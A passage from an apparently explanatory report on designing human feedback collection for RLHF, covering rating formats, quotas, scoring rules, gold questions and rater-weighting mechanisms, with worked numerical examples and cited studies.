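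The simple method, regularised averaging, takes the share of people who gave each answer and moves it part of the way towards the usual distribution. For example, if 60% of a small group approve of something, the usual figure is 50%, and the usual figure gets a weight of 0.2, the estimate is

$$0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.58$$

The more sophisticated method trains a small neural network on earlier questions to predict the larger group's answers. The network can learn, for instance, that one worker is usually harsh, so a mild complaint from that worker suggests that others will approve.

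With answers reduced to five points, the network needed about ten people to match regularised averaging with 18, or 44% fewer. With all 11 points, it needed 54% fewer. With two points, it needed about 17 people, because a yes or no gives little information about how strict a person is. The researchers converted the 11-point answers into coarser ones and assigned neutral answers to yes or no at random, so asking people directly on a two-point scale might have produced better data.

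RLHF typically discards this detail, as Anthropic did when it reduced its eight-point scale to two points. When Kagrecha and colleagues measured success in a way closer to reward-model training, the saving at five points fell to 29%. The network also needs extra answers to learn from, which reduce the overall saving to 20% in their example with 10,000 items. It must also have enough answers from each person to learn their habits. The study did not test the method on judgements of AI outputs.

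### Neighbouring items and tired raters

An item can affect the score of the next one. A mediocre answer may look good after several terrible ones, which is called a contrast effect. A rater's low opinion can also carry over to the next answer. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence of both effects across three crowdsourced datasets. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported a contrast effect, saying they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones.

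A developer can show each rater the items in a different random order. Each rater's scores will still depend on what they have just read, but a bad answer won't distort every rater's score for the same item, so averaging the scores will partly cancel out the errors. If raters are ranking outputs, the developer should also vary which outputs appear together.

Long bundles also tire raters. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, people judged up to 50 tweets for one quality and then the same tweets for the other. They marked 59.0% as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second set of answers worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the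 last batches. The trend was clear for two of them, and agreement fell fastest in the same batches. Longer runs can also occur because neighbouring items happen to be alike, so the developer should compare each rater's runs with other raters' labels for the same items.

### Contradictions as a check

If a rater prefers output A to B, B to C, and C to A, their judgements are intransitive, and no ranking fits all three. The developer can detect this only by asking for each comparison separately, because a ranking can't record intransitive judgements.

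One such cycle is weak evidence of carelessness. A rater who clicks at random produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. An honest rater who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, independently each time, produces a cycle 13% of the time. Over 40 triples, the developer would expect about ten cycles from the random clicker and five from the honest rater. The honest rater produces more cycles when the answers are closer in reward. A lazy rater who always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

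Cycles can also come from careful judgements about several qualities. Suppose a rater scores three answers as follows and always prefers the one that wins on more qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity. A reward model trained on these three choices would give all three answers the same reward, since each wins once and loses once. The developer can see what happened from the separate scores, and a guideline that puts accuracy first would rank A first. Some payment rules also use three linked comparisons to reward honest reports.

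### Matching the format to the target

Raters should check each output's factual accuracy by answering a specific question, separately from judging its style. Showing two outputs together can help raters mark shared errors consistently, as it did for the translators, but the developer should still collect a verdict on each output.

To measure a rater's own preference, a direct comparison works best, or a ranking if the outputs are short. Raters should make this choice before answering any questions about particular qualities, so that those questions don't influence it. A developer who wants to know how opinion is spread across a community can use a scale with at least five points and ask the same people about many items.

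A written standard usually calls for a yes-or-no question about each rule. OpenAI first asked its InstructGPT raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. It instead asked about things raters could see, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

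Ranking several models is a different task from assessing one. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested AI judges of translations and found that showing them two translations together improved their rankings for accuracy and fluency, but not their overall success at locating errors. The judges missed more errors, although a larger share of those they marked were real. Human raters may behave differently, but a developer can check by trying both formats on a small sample before choosing one.

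Some developers need both a ranking of outputs and a pass mark. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare and score 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from scores (0.697). Each expert made 3,060 comparisons and gave only 250 scores, but comparisons kept an advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

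Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the paintings and fixed the five-point scale using the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Adding these fixed points reduced the average difference between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 points to 0.16. A developer could do the same with AI outputs by having raters score a small set carefully and compare the rest.

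## Limiting how often a rater may give each verdict

Asking for several judgements together saves reading time and can change what a rater gains by misreporting. Suppose a rater likes the product and would approve everything the model writes. Nothing discourages this if the developer asks about one output at a time. But if the developer shows 20 outputs and allows exactly 10 approvals, every approval of a bad output leaves one fewer for the good ones. This limit, called a quota, gives the rater a reason to separate good outputs from bad ones, at no extra cost to the developer.

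### Twenty outputs and ten approvals

Suppose a rater judges 20 outputs, each with a 50% chance of being good, independently of the others. The rater gets 3 units of satisfaction from approving a good output, 1 from approving a bad one and none from rejecting either. Without a quota, the rater approves all 20, and about 10 of those verdicts are wrong.

A rater who must approve exactly 10 outputs gains 2 units by approving a good output instead of a bad one. They therefore approve the good outputs first and use any remaining approvals on bad ones. The same holds for other numbers, as long as the rater gets more from approving a good output than a bad one.

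An honest rater would do the same, but the quota forces some misreports on both of them. If 12 outputs are good, they have to reject two good ones. If only seven are good, they have to approve three bad ones. The batch contains exactly 10 good outputs just 18% of the time. If $G$ is the number of good outputs, the average number of forced misreports is

$$\text{average of } |G - 10| = 10 \times \frac{\binom{20}{10}}{2^{20}} \approx 1.8$$

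or 9% of the verdicts. With 200 outputs and 100 approvals, the average is about 5.6, or only 3%. Chance variation in the number of good outputs grows more slowly than the batch, so a larger batch makes the quota more accurate.

The quota makes honest raters' data worse and lenient raters' data better. With 20 outputs, it reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 18% of raters would otherwise approve everything. With 200 outputs, the threshold falls below 6%.

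Raters who judge the outputs one at a time and can't go back make just as many forced misreports, but all of them come at the end, after one verdict has run out. In the 20-output example, the quota determines the last three or four verdicts on average. The developer can avoid concentrating the misreports at the end by letting raters revise their verdicts before they submit the batch.

### The linking mechanism

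Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, developed the general theory. Their mechanism links many copies of the same decision. On each copy, every participant has a type, which describes how much they want each possible result. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The designer works out how often each type should occur.
2. Each participant reports a type for every copy, and the reports must match those frequencies.
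3. On each copy, the designer chooses the result that would be right if the reports were true.

In one of their examples, two people choose between options A and B. Each may prefer either option strongly or slightly, and these four types are equally common. The designer wants the stronger preference to win. If there is only one choice, both people will claim to care strongly. Over 40 choices, each person has to report every type 10 times, so anyone who uses a "strong" report on a slight preference has one fewer for when they do care strongly. A developer could limit "much better" verdicts in the same way.

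The theorem assumes that the copies are independent, that different people's types are independent, and that a person's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with each copy. The designer must also know how often each type occurs. The designer's target must be efficient for the participants, meaning that no other rule would make one of them better off on average without making another worse off.

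Under these assumptions, Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that there is always an equilibrium, a set of strategies where nobody gains by changing only their own, in which everyone is approximately truthful. As the number of copies grows, the chance of a wrong result on any one copy shrinks towards zero. Other equilibria may exist, but they leave participants almost as well off as the target would. A participant who is approximately truthful is also nearly that well off whatever the others do.

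The lenient rater in the 20-output example doesn't fit this theorem, because the efficient result for that rater is to approve everything. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) covers this case with a weaker condition, cyclical monotonicity, which requires that a rater can't gain by shuffling their reports among types while keeping the frequencies the same. With two verdicts, this means that approving a good output and rejecting a bad one must be worth at least as much to the rater as approving the bad one and rejecting the good one. For the lenient rater, the first pair is worth 3 + 0 and the second 1 + 0, so the condition holds.

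### Scales with more than two verdicts

Jackson and Sonnenschein originally defined an approximately truthful strategy as one that misreports as rarely as the quota allows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) showed that raters may prefer to misreport more often than the quota requires.

Suppose a rater has to call one output excellent, one acceptable and one poor, but thinks that two are excellent and one is acceptable. The rater could satisfy the quota with a single misreport by calling one of the excellent outputs poor. If that seems too harsh, the rater may instead call one excellent output acceptable and the acceptable one poor, which takes two misreports.

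Under the corrected bound, if there are $m$ types, a rater may misreport up to $m - 1$ times as often as the quota requires. The bound is unchanged for a choice between "good" and "bad", but on a five-point scale there can be four times the minimum number of misreports. The share of misreports still falls towards zero as the batch grows, so the main theorem still holds.

These extra misreports may do little damage. If five outputs deserve 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rater must use each score once, they might report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four scores are then wrong, but only by one point each, and no output scores higher than a better one. The rater could also meet the quota with a single misreport, but that would mean giving a 5 to one of the two worst outputs.

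Finer scales do need much larger batches. For one rater judging $K$ outputs, Ball and Kattwinkel's upper bound on the expected share of wrong results is

$$\frac{(m-1)^{3/2}}{2\sqrt{K}}$$

To guarantee that at most 5% of verdicts are wrong, a developer needs a batch of 100 outputs if raters choose between two verdicts, and 6,400 if they choose among five. These sizes allow for the worst case, so a smaller batch may be enough in practice.

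### Fixing the average score

A quota on every score is stricter than necessary if the developer's only worry is that some raters are generous and others harsh. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) considers a school that relies on a teacher to grade students but doesn't know the teacher's bias. Under a budget mechanism, the teacher may give any grades that add up to a fixed total.

Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, restate the problem in a form that shows why this works. Let $\omega_i$ be the score that output $i$ deserves, $a_i$ the score it receives and $\lambda$ the rater's bias. A rater who wants every score to be $\lambda$ points too high tries to make $\sum(a_i - \omega_i - \lambda)^2$ as small as possible. For $n$ outputs,

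$$\sum(a_i - \omega_i - \lambda)^2 = \sum(a_i - \omega_i)^2 - 2\lambda\sum(a_i - \omega_i) + n\lambda^2$$

If the total of the scores is fixed, the last two terms don't depend on how the rater divides it. All the rater can do is reduce the first term, which is what the developer wants. The total has to be fixed because a rater with a very large bias cares about almost nothing except the total, and would choose whichever reports raised it.

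Suppose five answers deserve 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the scores must add up to 15. A generous rater would like to give 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, but has to remove five points and would least mind taking one from each answer. A harsh rater who would like to give 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 has to add one to each. Both report the deserved scores, so the developer doesn't need to find out which rater is generous and which is harsh.

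Frankel proved that a budget gives the best possible worst-case result when the bias is a constant of unknown size. A budget fails if the rater dislikes extreme scores, because five 3s also add up to 15. In that case the developer can also fix the sum of the squared scores, which would be 49 here, while five 3s give 45. If the developer knows only that the rater also wants better outputs to get higher scores, Frankel's solution is to have the rater rank the outputs and give each place a predetermined score.

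### When nobody knows how many outputs are good

All these rules depend on the developer knowing roughly what the batch contains. Suppose the model improves between rounds, so that 70% of its outputs are good, but the quota still allows 10 approvals in 20. Raters now have to misreport about four verdicts, or 20%. A larger batch no longer helps, because raters would still have to misreport about 40 in 200. The approval rate also stays at 50%, which hides the improvement.

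Ball and Kattwinkel proved that in large batches the share of wrong results is at most $m - 1$ times the error in the quota. With two possible verdicts, a quota that is 5 percentage points too low makes at most 5% of verdicts wrong. They also showed that, without payments, no way of linking the decisions reaches the target for every share of good outputs, even within a narrow range, unless the rater already wants what the developer wants.

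Two obvious fixes fail for this reason. If the developer allows between 8 and 12 approvals, a lenient rater will use all 12 even when fewer than 12 outputs are good. If the developer instead sets the quota from the rater's verdicts on a trial batch, the rater can overstate quality in the trial to get more approvals later.

Payments can solve the problem in principle. If the developer charged the lenient rater the equivalent of 2 units for each approval, the rater would still gain 1 by approving a good output but would lose 1 by approving a bad one. They would then approve exactly the good outputs, however many there were. But the developer would have to know how the rater weighs money against approvals, and Frankel points out that a designer may not know this.

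It is more practical to have trusted experts check a random sample of outputs in each round. A sample of 400 usually estimates the share of good outputs to within 5 percentage points. The developer can also mix outputs from the old and new models in one batch. Suppose a batch contains 100 outputs from each model, 50 of the old model's and 70 of the new model's are good, and raters may approve 100 in total. If they approve only good outputs and choose among them at random, about 58 approvals will go to the new model and 42 to the old one, so the improvement is visible again.

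Outputs that succeed or fail together cause a similar problem. If all 20 programs in a batch use the same faulty library, all 20 may be bad, and the rater still has to approve 10. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair, the average share of forced misreports is about 15% for 20 outputs and still about 13% for 200. A batch should therefore draw on many unrelated prompts.

### Careless, hostile and colluding raters

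A quota does not make raters read the outputs. A rater who approves the first 10 outputs and rejects the rest meets the quota but gets half the verdicts wrong, the same as a rater who approves everything. The quota also makes such a rater harder for the developer to spot, because their approval rate is no longer 100%.

A rater who wants bad outputs approved will approve the bad ones first. In the 20-output example, about 18 of their verdicts will be wrong, compared with 20 if they were free to approve every bad output and reject every good one. This rater fails the cyclical monotonicity condition, because they gain by reversing their reports. Ball and Kattwinkel proved that in such cases no linked mechanism can reach the target, even with payments based only on raters' reports. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside those reports about which outputs are good.

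Jackson and Sonnenschein's defence against collusion doesn't suit raters who judge the same outputs. When more than two people take part, their mechanism checks whether people's reports look too closely related and, if so, replaces them with random ones. This makes sense when people's types are independent. But two honest raters who judge the same 20 outputs should agree on most of them, so the check would mistake their agreement for collusion. Without the check, three colluders on a panel of five could win a majority for any 10 outputs they liked, because the quota limits only how many outputs they can push through.

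A company that supplies judgements might also control how its raters examine the outputs. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are good, and the developer approves any group in which at least half are good. A supplier that wants more approvals could use a crude test that passes all 40 good outputs and 40 bad ones, and the developer would approve all 80. If the developer instead commits to exactly 40 approvals, the crude test produces no extra approvals. The developer would approve 40 of the 80 at random, and about 20 of those would be bad. A supplier that cares at all about quality would therefore choose a better test.

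*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the decision-maker knows neither the expert's bias nor which tests the expert can run. A quota then minimises the worst-case regret, the largest possible shortfall from what the decision-maker could have achieved with that knowledge. The expert must share the decision-maker's aim apart from a bias for or against particular decisions, such as approval, so the result doesn't cover a supplier who specifically wants bad outputs approved. The model also leaves out the cost of testing, so it doesn't show that a quota would persuade a supplier to pay for more careful work.

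### Evidence from ratings

No published experiment appears to have had people judge AI outputs under a binding quota. The closest is *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality and a separate copy of the model scored them from 1 to 5. In some conditions, the rater was told that each score stood for a fifth of all applications. This was guidance rather than a quota, because the model could still give every application a 4.

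When it judged five applications at a time, the model gave each score close to 20% of the time. The average error for applications judged singly was about 0.7 points. Judging five together reduced the error by about 0.2 points, but stating the target distribution changed it by only about 0.01. When the same model rated chief executives of large American companies, it put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, or 0.8% when it judged them in groups of five. A developer who wants a particular distribution from an AI judge evidently has to enforce it.

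Evidence about people comes from staff appraisal, where companies call such quotas forced distributions. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports an experiment in which supervisors' ratings determined workers' bonuses. Workers were about 6% to 12% more productive when supervisors had to follow a forced distribution. The effect was less clear among people who had already worked under unrestricted ratings, and in one variant the forced distribution did harm. Cardinaels and Feichter, in *Forced rating systems from employee and supervisor perspectives*, found no difference in performance or effort on a creative task. Both results concern how hard people work when someone grades them, so they are little help to a developer who needs to know whether the grades are accurate.

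*Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) found that raters considered a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary scale. They minded it more when the people they rated differed little in performance. Raters of AI outputs may likewise mind it more as a model improves and its answers become more alike.

Leniency may also be a smaller problem with AI outputs than with colleagues. In an experiment that Rilke and Sliwka reanalysed, people rated workers about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the rating determined the worker's bonus, and AI models don't receive bonuses. Before imposing a quota, a developer can test its raters for leniency on a few hundred outputs that experts have already judged. If the raters are lenient, the developer can randomly assign half of them to a quota and count the errors in each group,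 then repeat the test with a different share of good outputs to see how many errors a quota adds when it doesn't match that share.

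## Checking raters against known outcomes and adjusting their influence

A quota can't show whether any one verdict is right, but the developer can check some verdicts against a known outcome, such as whether a program crashes or how an expert has already answered the question. The developer can then pay raters for accuracy, drop careless ones, or give accurate raters more influence in later rounds.

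### Paying for a stated probability

When raters are paid a bonus for correct verdicts, their answers don't show how sure they are. A rater who thinks a program has a 70% chance of working will say "works", and so will one who is 99% sure. Under a proper scoring rule, raters report the probability itself, and their expected payment is highest when they state their real belief.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule. The rater reports a probability $p$, and the outcome $r$ is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then deducts $(p-r)^2$ from a fixed payment. For a rater whose real belief is $b$, the expected deduction is

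$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The rater can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if they report $p = b$. A rater who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

Some other measures of accuracy look just as reasonable but reward exaggeration. If the deduction is the plain distance between $p$ and $r$, the same rater expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes 0.49 and one who is certain of 1. Under the plain distance, the first does best by reporting 0. The developer then sees a tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favour 1.

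Real people don't always respond to a proper scoring rule as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, under which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Participants who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully, and their false reports were biased towards the middle of the scale. When people chose directly among the payment options behind the reports, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. Truthful reports were most common when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives.

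The payment rule may be one reason. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 minus the quadratic loss. A rater who thinks an event has a probability of 0.7, and reports that, has a 91% chance of winning if the event happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't, which averages 79%. Reporting 0.5 gives a 75% chance either way. A rater who dislikes the 51% may report something closer to 0.5, which lowers the average chance of winning by at most four percentage points.

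These experiments didn't involve AI outputs. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by the same economists, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice. A developer could tell raters that honest reports pay best without showing them the formula, then use items with known answers to check whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

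### The contract behind a gold question

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work mainly to detect low effort. The developer compares a rater's verdicts on these items with the known answers and bases a bonus or dismissal on the result.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by overlapping teams, treat this as a contract problem. In the simplest version, the rater judges a share $q$ of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The developer can't see $q$, so it checks $n$ items and pays a bonus on top of the base wage if the rater passes. Taking more care requires more effort from the rater. The rater also dislikes risk, so the developer has to pay extra to compensate for the chance that a careful rater loses the bonus through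 bad luck.

More checks make a careful rater less likely to fail through bad luck. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can take less care, until they are only just above the pass mark. The developer therefore does worse than it would if it could see $q$ directly, and in both papers this shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. It would shrink exponentially if raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of care.

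Liu, Wang and colleagues also analysed a contract in which pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which they prove is the best rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 to 400 checks divides the shortfall by about 2.3 under the bonus and by 4 under the steadily rising payment. The rates leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to work out which contract is better with 20 checks.

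### Choosing the questions

An expert's verdict is a poor answer key for preferences. Suppose that on each item, 70% of careful people would choose answer A. A careful rater would then agree with a careful expert 58% of the time, and an otherwise careful rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items would agree with the expert 56.4% of the time. The developer would need more than 10,000 checks to tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If 95% of careful people would choose the same answer, about 190 checks would be enough.

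Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks four real preference datasets would require. On three of them, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked items per rater, even if the checker knew exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 judgements a week, a few hundred would need checking, and a developer with enough experts for that could have them do the rating instead.

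Gold questions avoid much of this problem because the developer can choose items on which careful people agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues say that the answer should be nearly certain and that the question should look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat it the same way. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

Ten questions would be too few. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items gets 90% of perfectly clear questions right, and so has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 29 questions. But a careful rater who slips on 2% of questions also has a 44% chance of making at least one mistake in 29. With 80 questions and four mistakes allowed, about 2% of such careful raters fail. The coin-flipping rater passes about 4% of the time if they also slip on 2% of the questions they read.

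To find clear questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to predict the preference for every pair of answers, and pick the pairs where its prediction is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the predictions matched more than 90% of the human labels in the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions. The answer key can still contain errors. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a perfect rater will appear to make four mistakes in 80, which uses up the whole allowance. The researchers suggest that experts filter the pairs the reward model picks.

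The experts should also check the gold questions for bias. A reward model that overrates long answers may be most certain when one answer is much longer than the other. If gold questions are chosen by the model's certainty, raters could fail for correctly rejecting a long answer and pass for choosing it without reading it. Clear questions are easier than the average item, so a rater can pass them by skimming and still misjudge the difficult ones.

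Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions with 90 people hired through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Some items were gold questions chosen by the reward model. Others were standard survey attention checks, which added an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on the ordinary items between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold questions, so they were better at identifying accurate raters. This doesn't show that the questions made anyone more careful, because the researchers formed the groups according to how people had answered the checks.

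If no questions have clear answers, the developer can use repeated items instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that these work better than expert checks when people disagree with one another but each person judges consistently. Their model assumes that careless raters answer at random, so it doesn't cover those who always choose the longer answer.

### Checking users with a stronger and a weaker model

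Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, but they aren't paid to read both answers, and the developer can't add gold questions because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while users who click at random should choose it half the time.

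If attentive users choose the stronger model with probability $\mu$, someone who pays attention to a share $q$ of the comparisons chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + q\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with attentiveness $q = 0.2$ will pick it about 27 times. Cai and Li's algorithm estimates how $q$ varies across users, then uses each user's record to estimate their $q$.

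The votes alone aren't enough to estimate both $\mu$ and $q$. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ produces the same pattern of votes as a user with $\mu = 1$ who pays attention a fifth of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons judged by experts. If all users have made the same number of comparisons, an error in $\mu$ doesn't change their order, because the algorithm then ranks them by how often they chose the stronger model.

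A developer using that ranking could also wrongly exclude people who read carefully but like the weaker model's shorter answers, because they look the same as people who click at random. The developer could group users by the kind of prompt they write, as Cai and Li suggest, but people can also differ in taste within a group.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They trained one chat model on all the data and another on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points across two sets of prompts and two assumptions about users.

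The benefit depends on how far apart the two models are:

| Chance that an attentive user prefers the stronger model | Win rate, all data | Win rate, filtered | Win rate if true attentiveness were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter cannot work when the models are equally strong. Cai and Li also argue against a very large gap in strength, because comparisons with a very weak answer are less useful for training. They conclude that a moderate gap is best, but the moderate and large gaps tied on win rate.

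### Carrying a rater's record into the next round

A pass mark sorts raters into two groups. A developer can use more of the information in their records by giving every rater a weight and updating it each round. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed such a mechanism for iterated RLHF. All raters start with a weight of 1, and each round works as follows:

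1. The current model writes two answers to each of $m$ prompts. For every pair, each rater reports a probability that the first answer is better.
2. The developer takes the weighted average of the reports on each pair and trains the model on these averages.
3. The developer observes which answer customers actually prefer, and records 1 for the first answer or 0 for the second.
4. The developer multiplies each rater's weight by 1 minus a step size times that rater's mean squared error in the round.

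In symbols, if rater $i$ reported $p_{ij}$ on pair $j$ and the outcome was $r_j$, the new weight is

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_{ij} - r_j)^2\right)$$

Every weight falls over time, but those of inaccurate raters fall faster. Hao and Duan set the step size $\alpha$ to $\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ for $N$ raters and $T$ rounds. With five raters, that is 0.32 for 14 rounds, the number of stages Meta used for Llama 2, and 0.12 for 100 rounds. The weights then develop like this:

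| Rater | Mean squared error | Weight after 14 rounds | Weight after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Always reports 50% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Reports 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

After 14 rounds, the accurate rater has only twice the weight of one who contributes no information. The mechanism removes wild guessers much faster than it removes people who always hedge.

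### What the regret bound promises

Hao and Duan judge the mechanism by its regret, which is the developer's total squared error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the developer eventually does about as well as if it had followed the best rater from the start.

The mechanism's regret is provably at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, which grows as $\sqrt{T}$. With a plain average of the reports, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so the average regret per round may never approach zero. The proof uses a case in which one rater is always exactly right and the others are badly wrong. If the raters are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, however, their average can be more accurate than the best of them.

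The bound is also weak over realistic periods. For five raters and 100 rounds it is about 27, or 0.27 per round, while a developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 50% would lose only 0.25 per round. The bound falls to 0.05 per round after about 2,900 rounds, or more than 55 years at one round a week. Actual regret may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case. The bound also depends on the number of updates rather than comparisons, so a developer who learns outcomes quickly could reach that number sooner by updating the weights after every few dozen comparisons.

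Hao and Duan's simulations used real Reddit posts as prompts but generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. As expected, the more accurate simulated raters gained influence, and average regret fell. The simulations can't show whether people would respond honestly to the incentives, because the simulated raters report whatever the program gives them.

### Do raters want weight, or a share of it?

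The claim that the mechanism is truthful depends on Hao and Duan's assumption that each rater wants to maximise the total of their own weights over all rounds. Under that assumption, the claim follows from a result by Roughgarden and Schrijvers. They proved that a weight update of this kind is truthful exactly when it is a proper scoring rule, and the quadratic rule is one. Even colluding forecasters can't raise their combined expected weight by misreporting.

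They also showed that the results depend heavily on how error is measured. If the developer cares about the plain distance between forecast and outcome, selfish forecasters make the problem harder than honest ones do. With this measure, and under mild technical conditions, no weighting method, truthful or not, makes the average regret vanish.

But a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so nobody loses influence if everyone's weight halves. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that when raters care about their share, the standard update, which Hao and Duan also use, no longer guarantees that honest reporting is a rater's best strategy.

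In their example, one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance, and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight together, so each unit of the first forecaster's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The forecaster can therefore increase their expected share by reporting more than 50%, which leaves them with slightly more weight if the event happens. With five raters and one pair per round, the best report is about 52% at a step size of 0.12 and 55% at 0.32. Even at the larger step size, the expected share rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the forecaster needs to know what the others will report.

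Freeman and colleagues repaired the rule by comparing each rater with the group. If rater $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, the new share is

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \pi_i\left(1 - \alpha\left(\ell_i - \sum_j \pi_j \ell_j\right)\right)$$

Raters who do better than the weighted average gain the share of influence that the others lose. The shares always add up to 1, so the developer avoids the rescaling that rewarded misreporting. A rater's new share falls linearly with their own loss, so under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best way to increase it. Regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same order as for standard methods that ignore incentives. For squared error, methods designed for honest forecasters can achieve lower regret.

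Freeman and colleagues tested the repaired rule's accuracy on forecasts of American football games from a public contest. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 people forecast all 267 games. The repaired rule did almost exactly as well as the standard update on these forecasts. People made the forecasts for the public contest, not under the repaired rule, so the test doesn't show whether the rule encourages honesty.

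### Raters who look several rounds ahead

The repaired rule gives raters no reason to misreport if they care only about their share in the next round. Raters who also care about later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues found.

They proposed another method for such raters, based on lotteries. Each round, the developer draws one winner, with better odds for more accurate reports, and then follows whoever has won the most rounds so far. An extra win can only help a rater, and honest reporting gives the best chance of winning each round, so raters have no reason to sacrifice one round for another. Freeman and colleagues proved that the method is truthful but couldn't prove that its regret vanishes.

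*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solved that problem with a closely related lottery. The method's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{TN}$, so it becomes large when there are many raters. For 100 raters, $\sqrt{N}$ is 10, while the $\sqrt{\ln N}$ in the bound for the repaired rule is about 2.1.

Their proof requires each rater to believe that the outcomes and the other raters' reports in one round are unrelated to those in other rounds. That is plausible for football games, but in iterated RLHF, this week's reports help train the model whose answers the raters judge next week, so the rounds are connected and the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

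Developers also often send each item to only one rater to save money, which slows learning. For that case, Freeman and colleagues give a truthful method with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that no choice of settings can improve that method's worst case. Halving the average regret per round then takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times when regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

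### Spending weight to change the model

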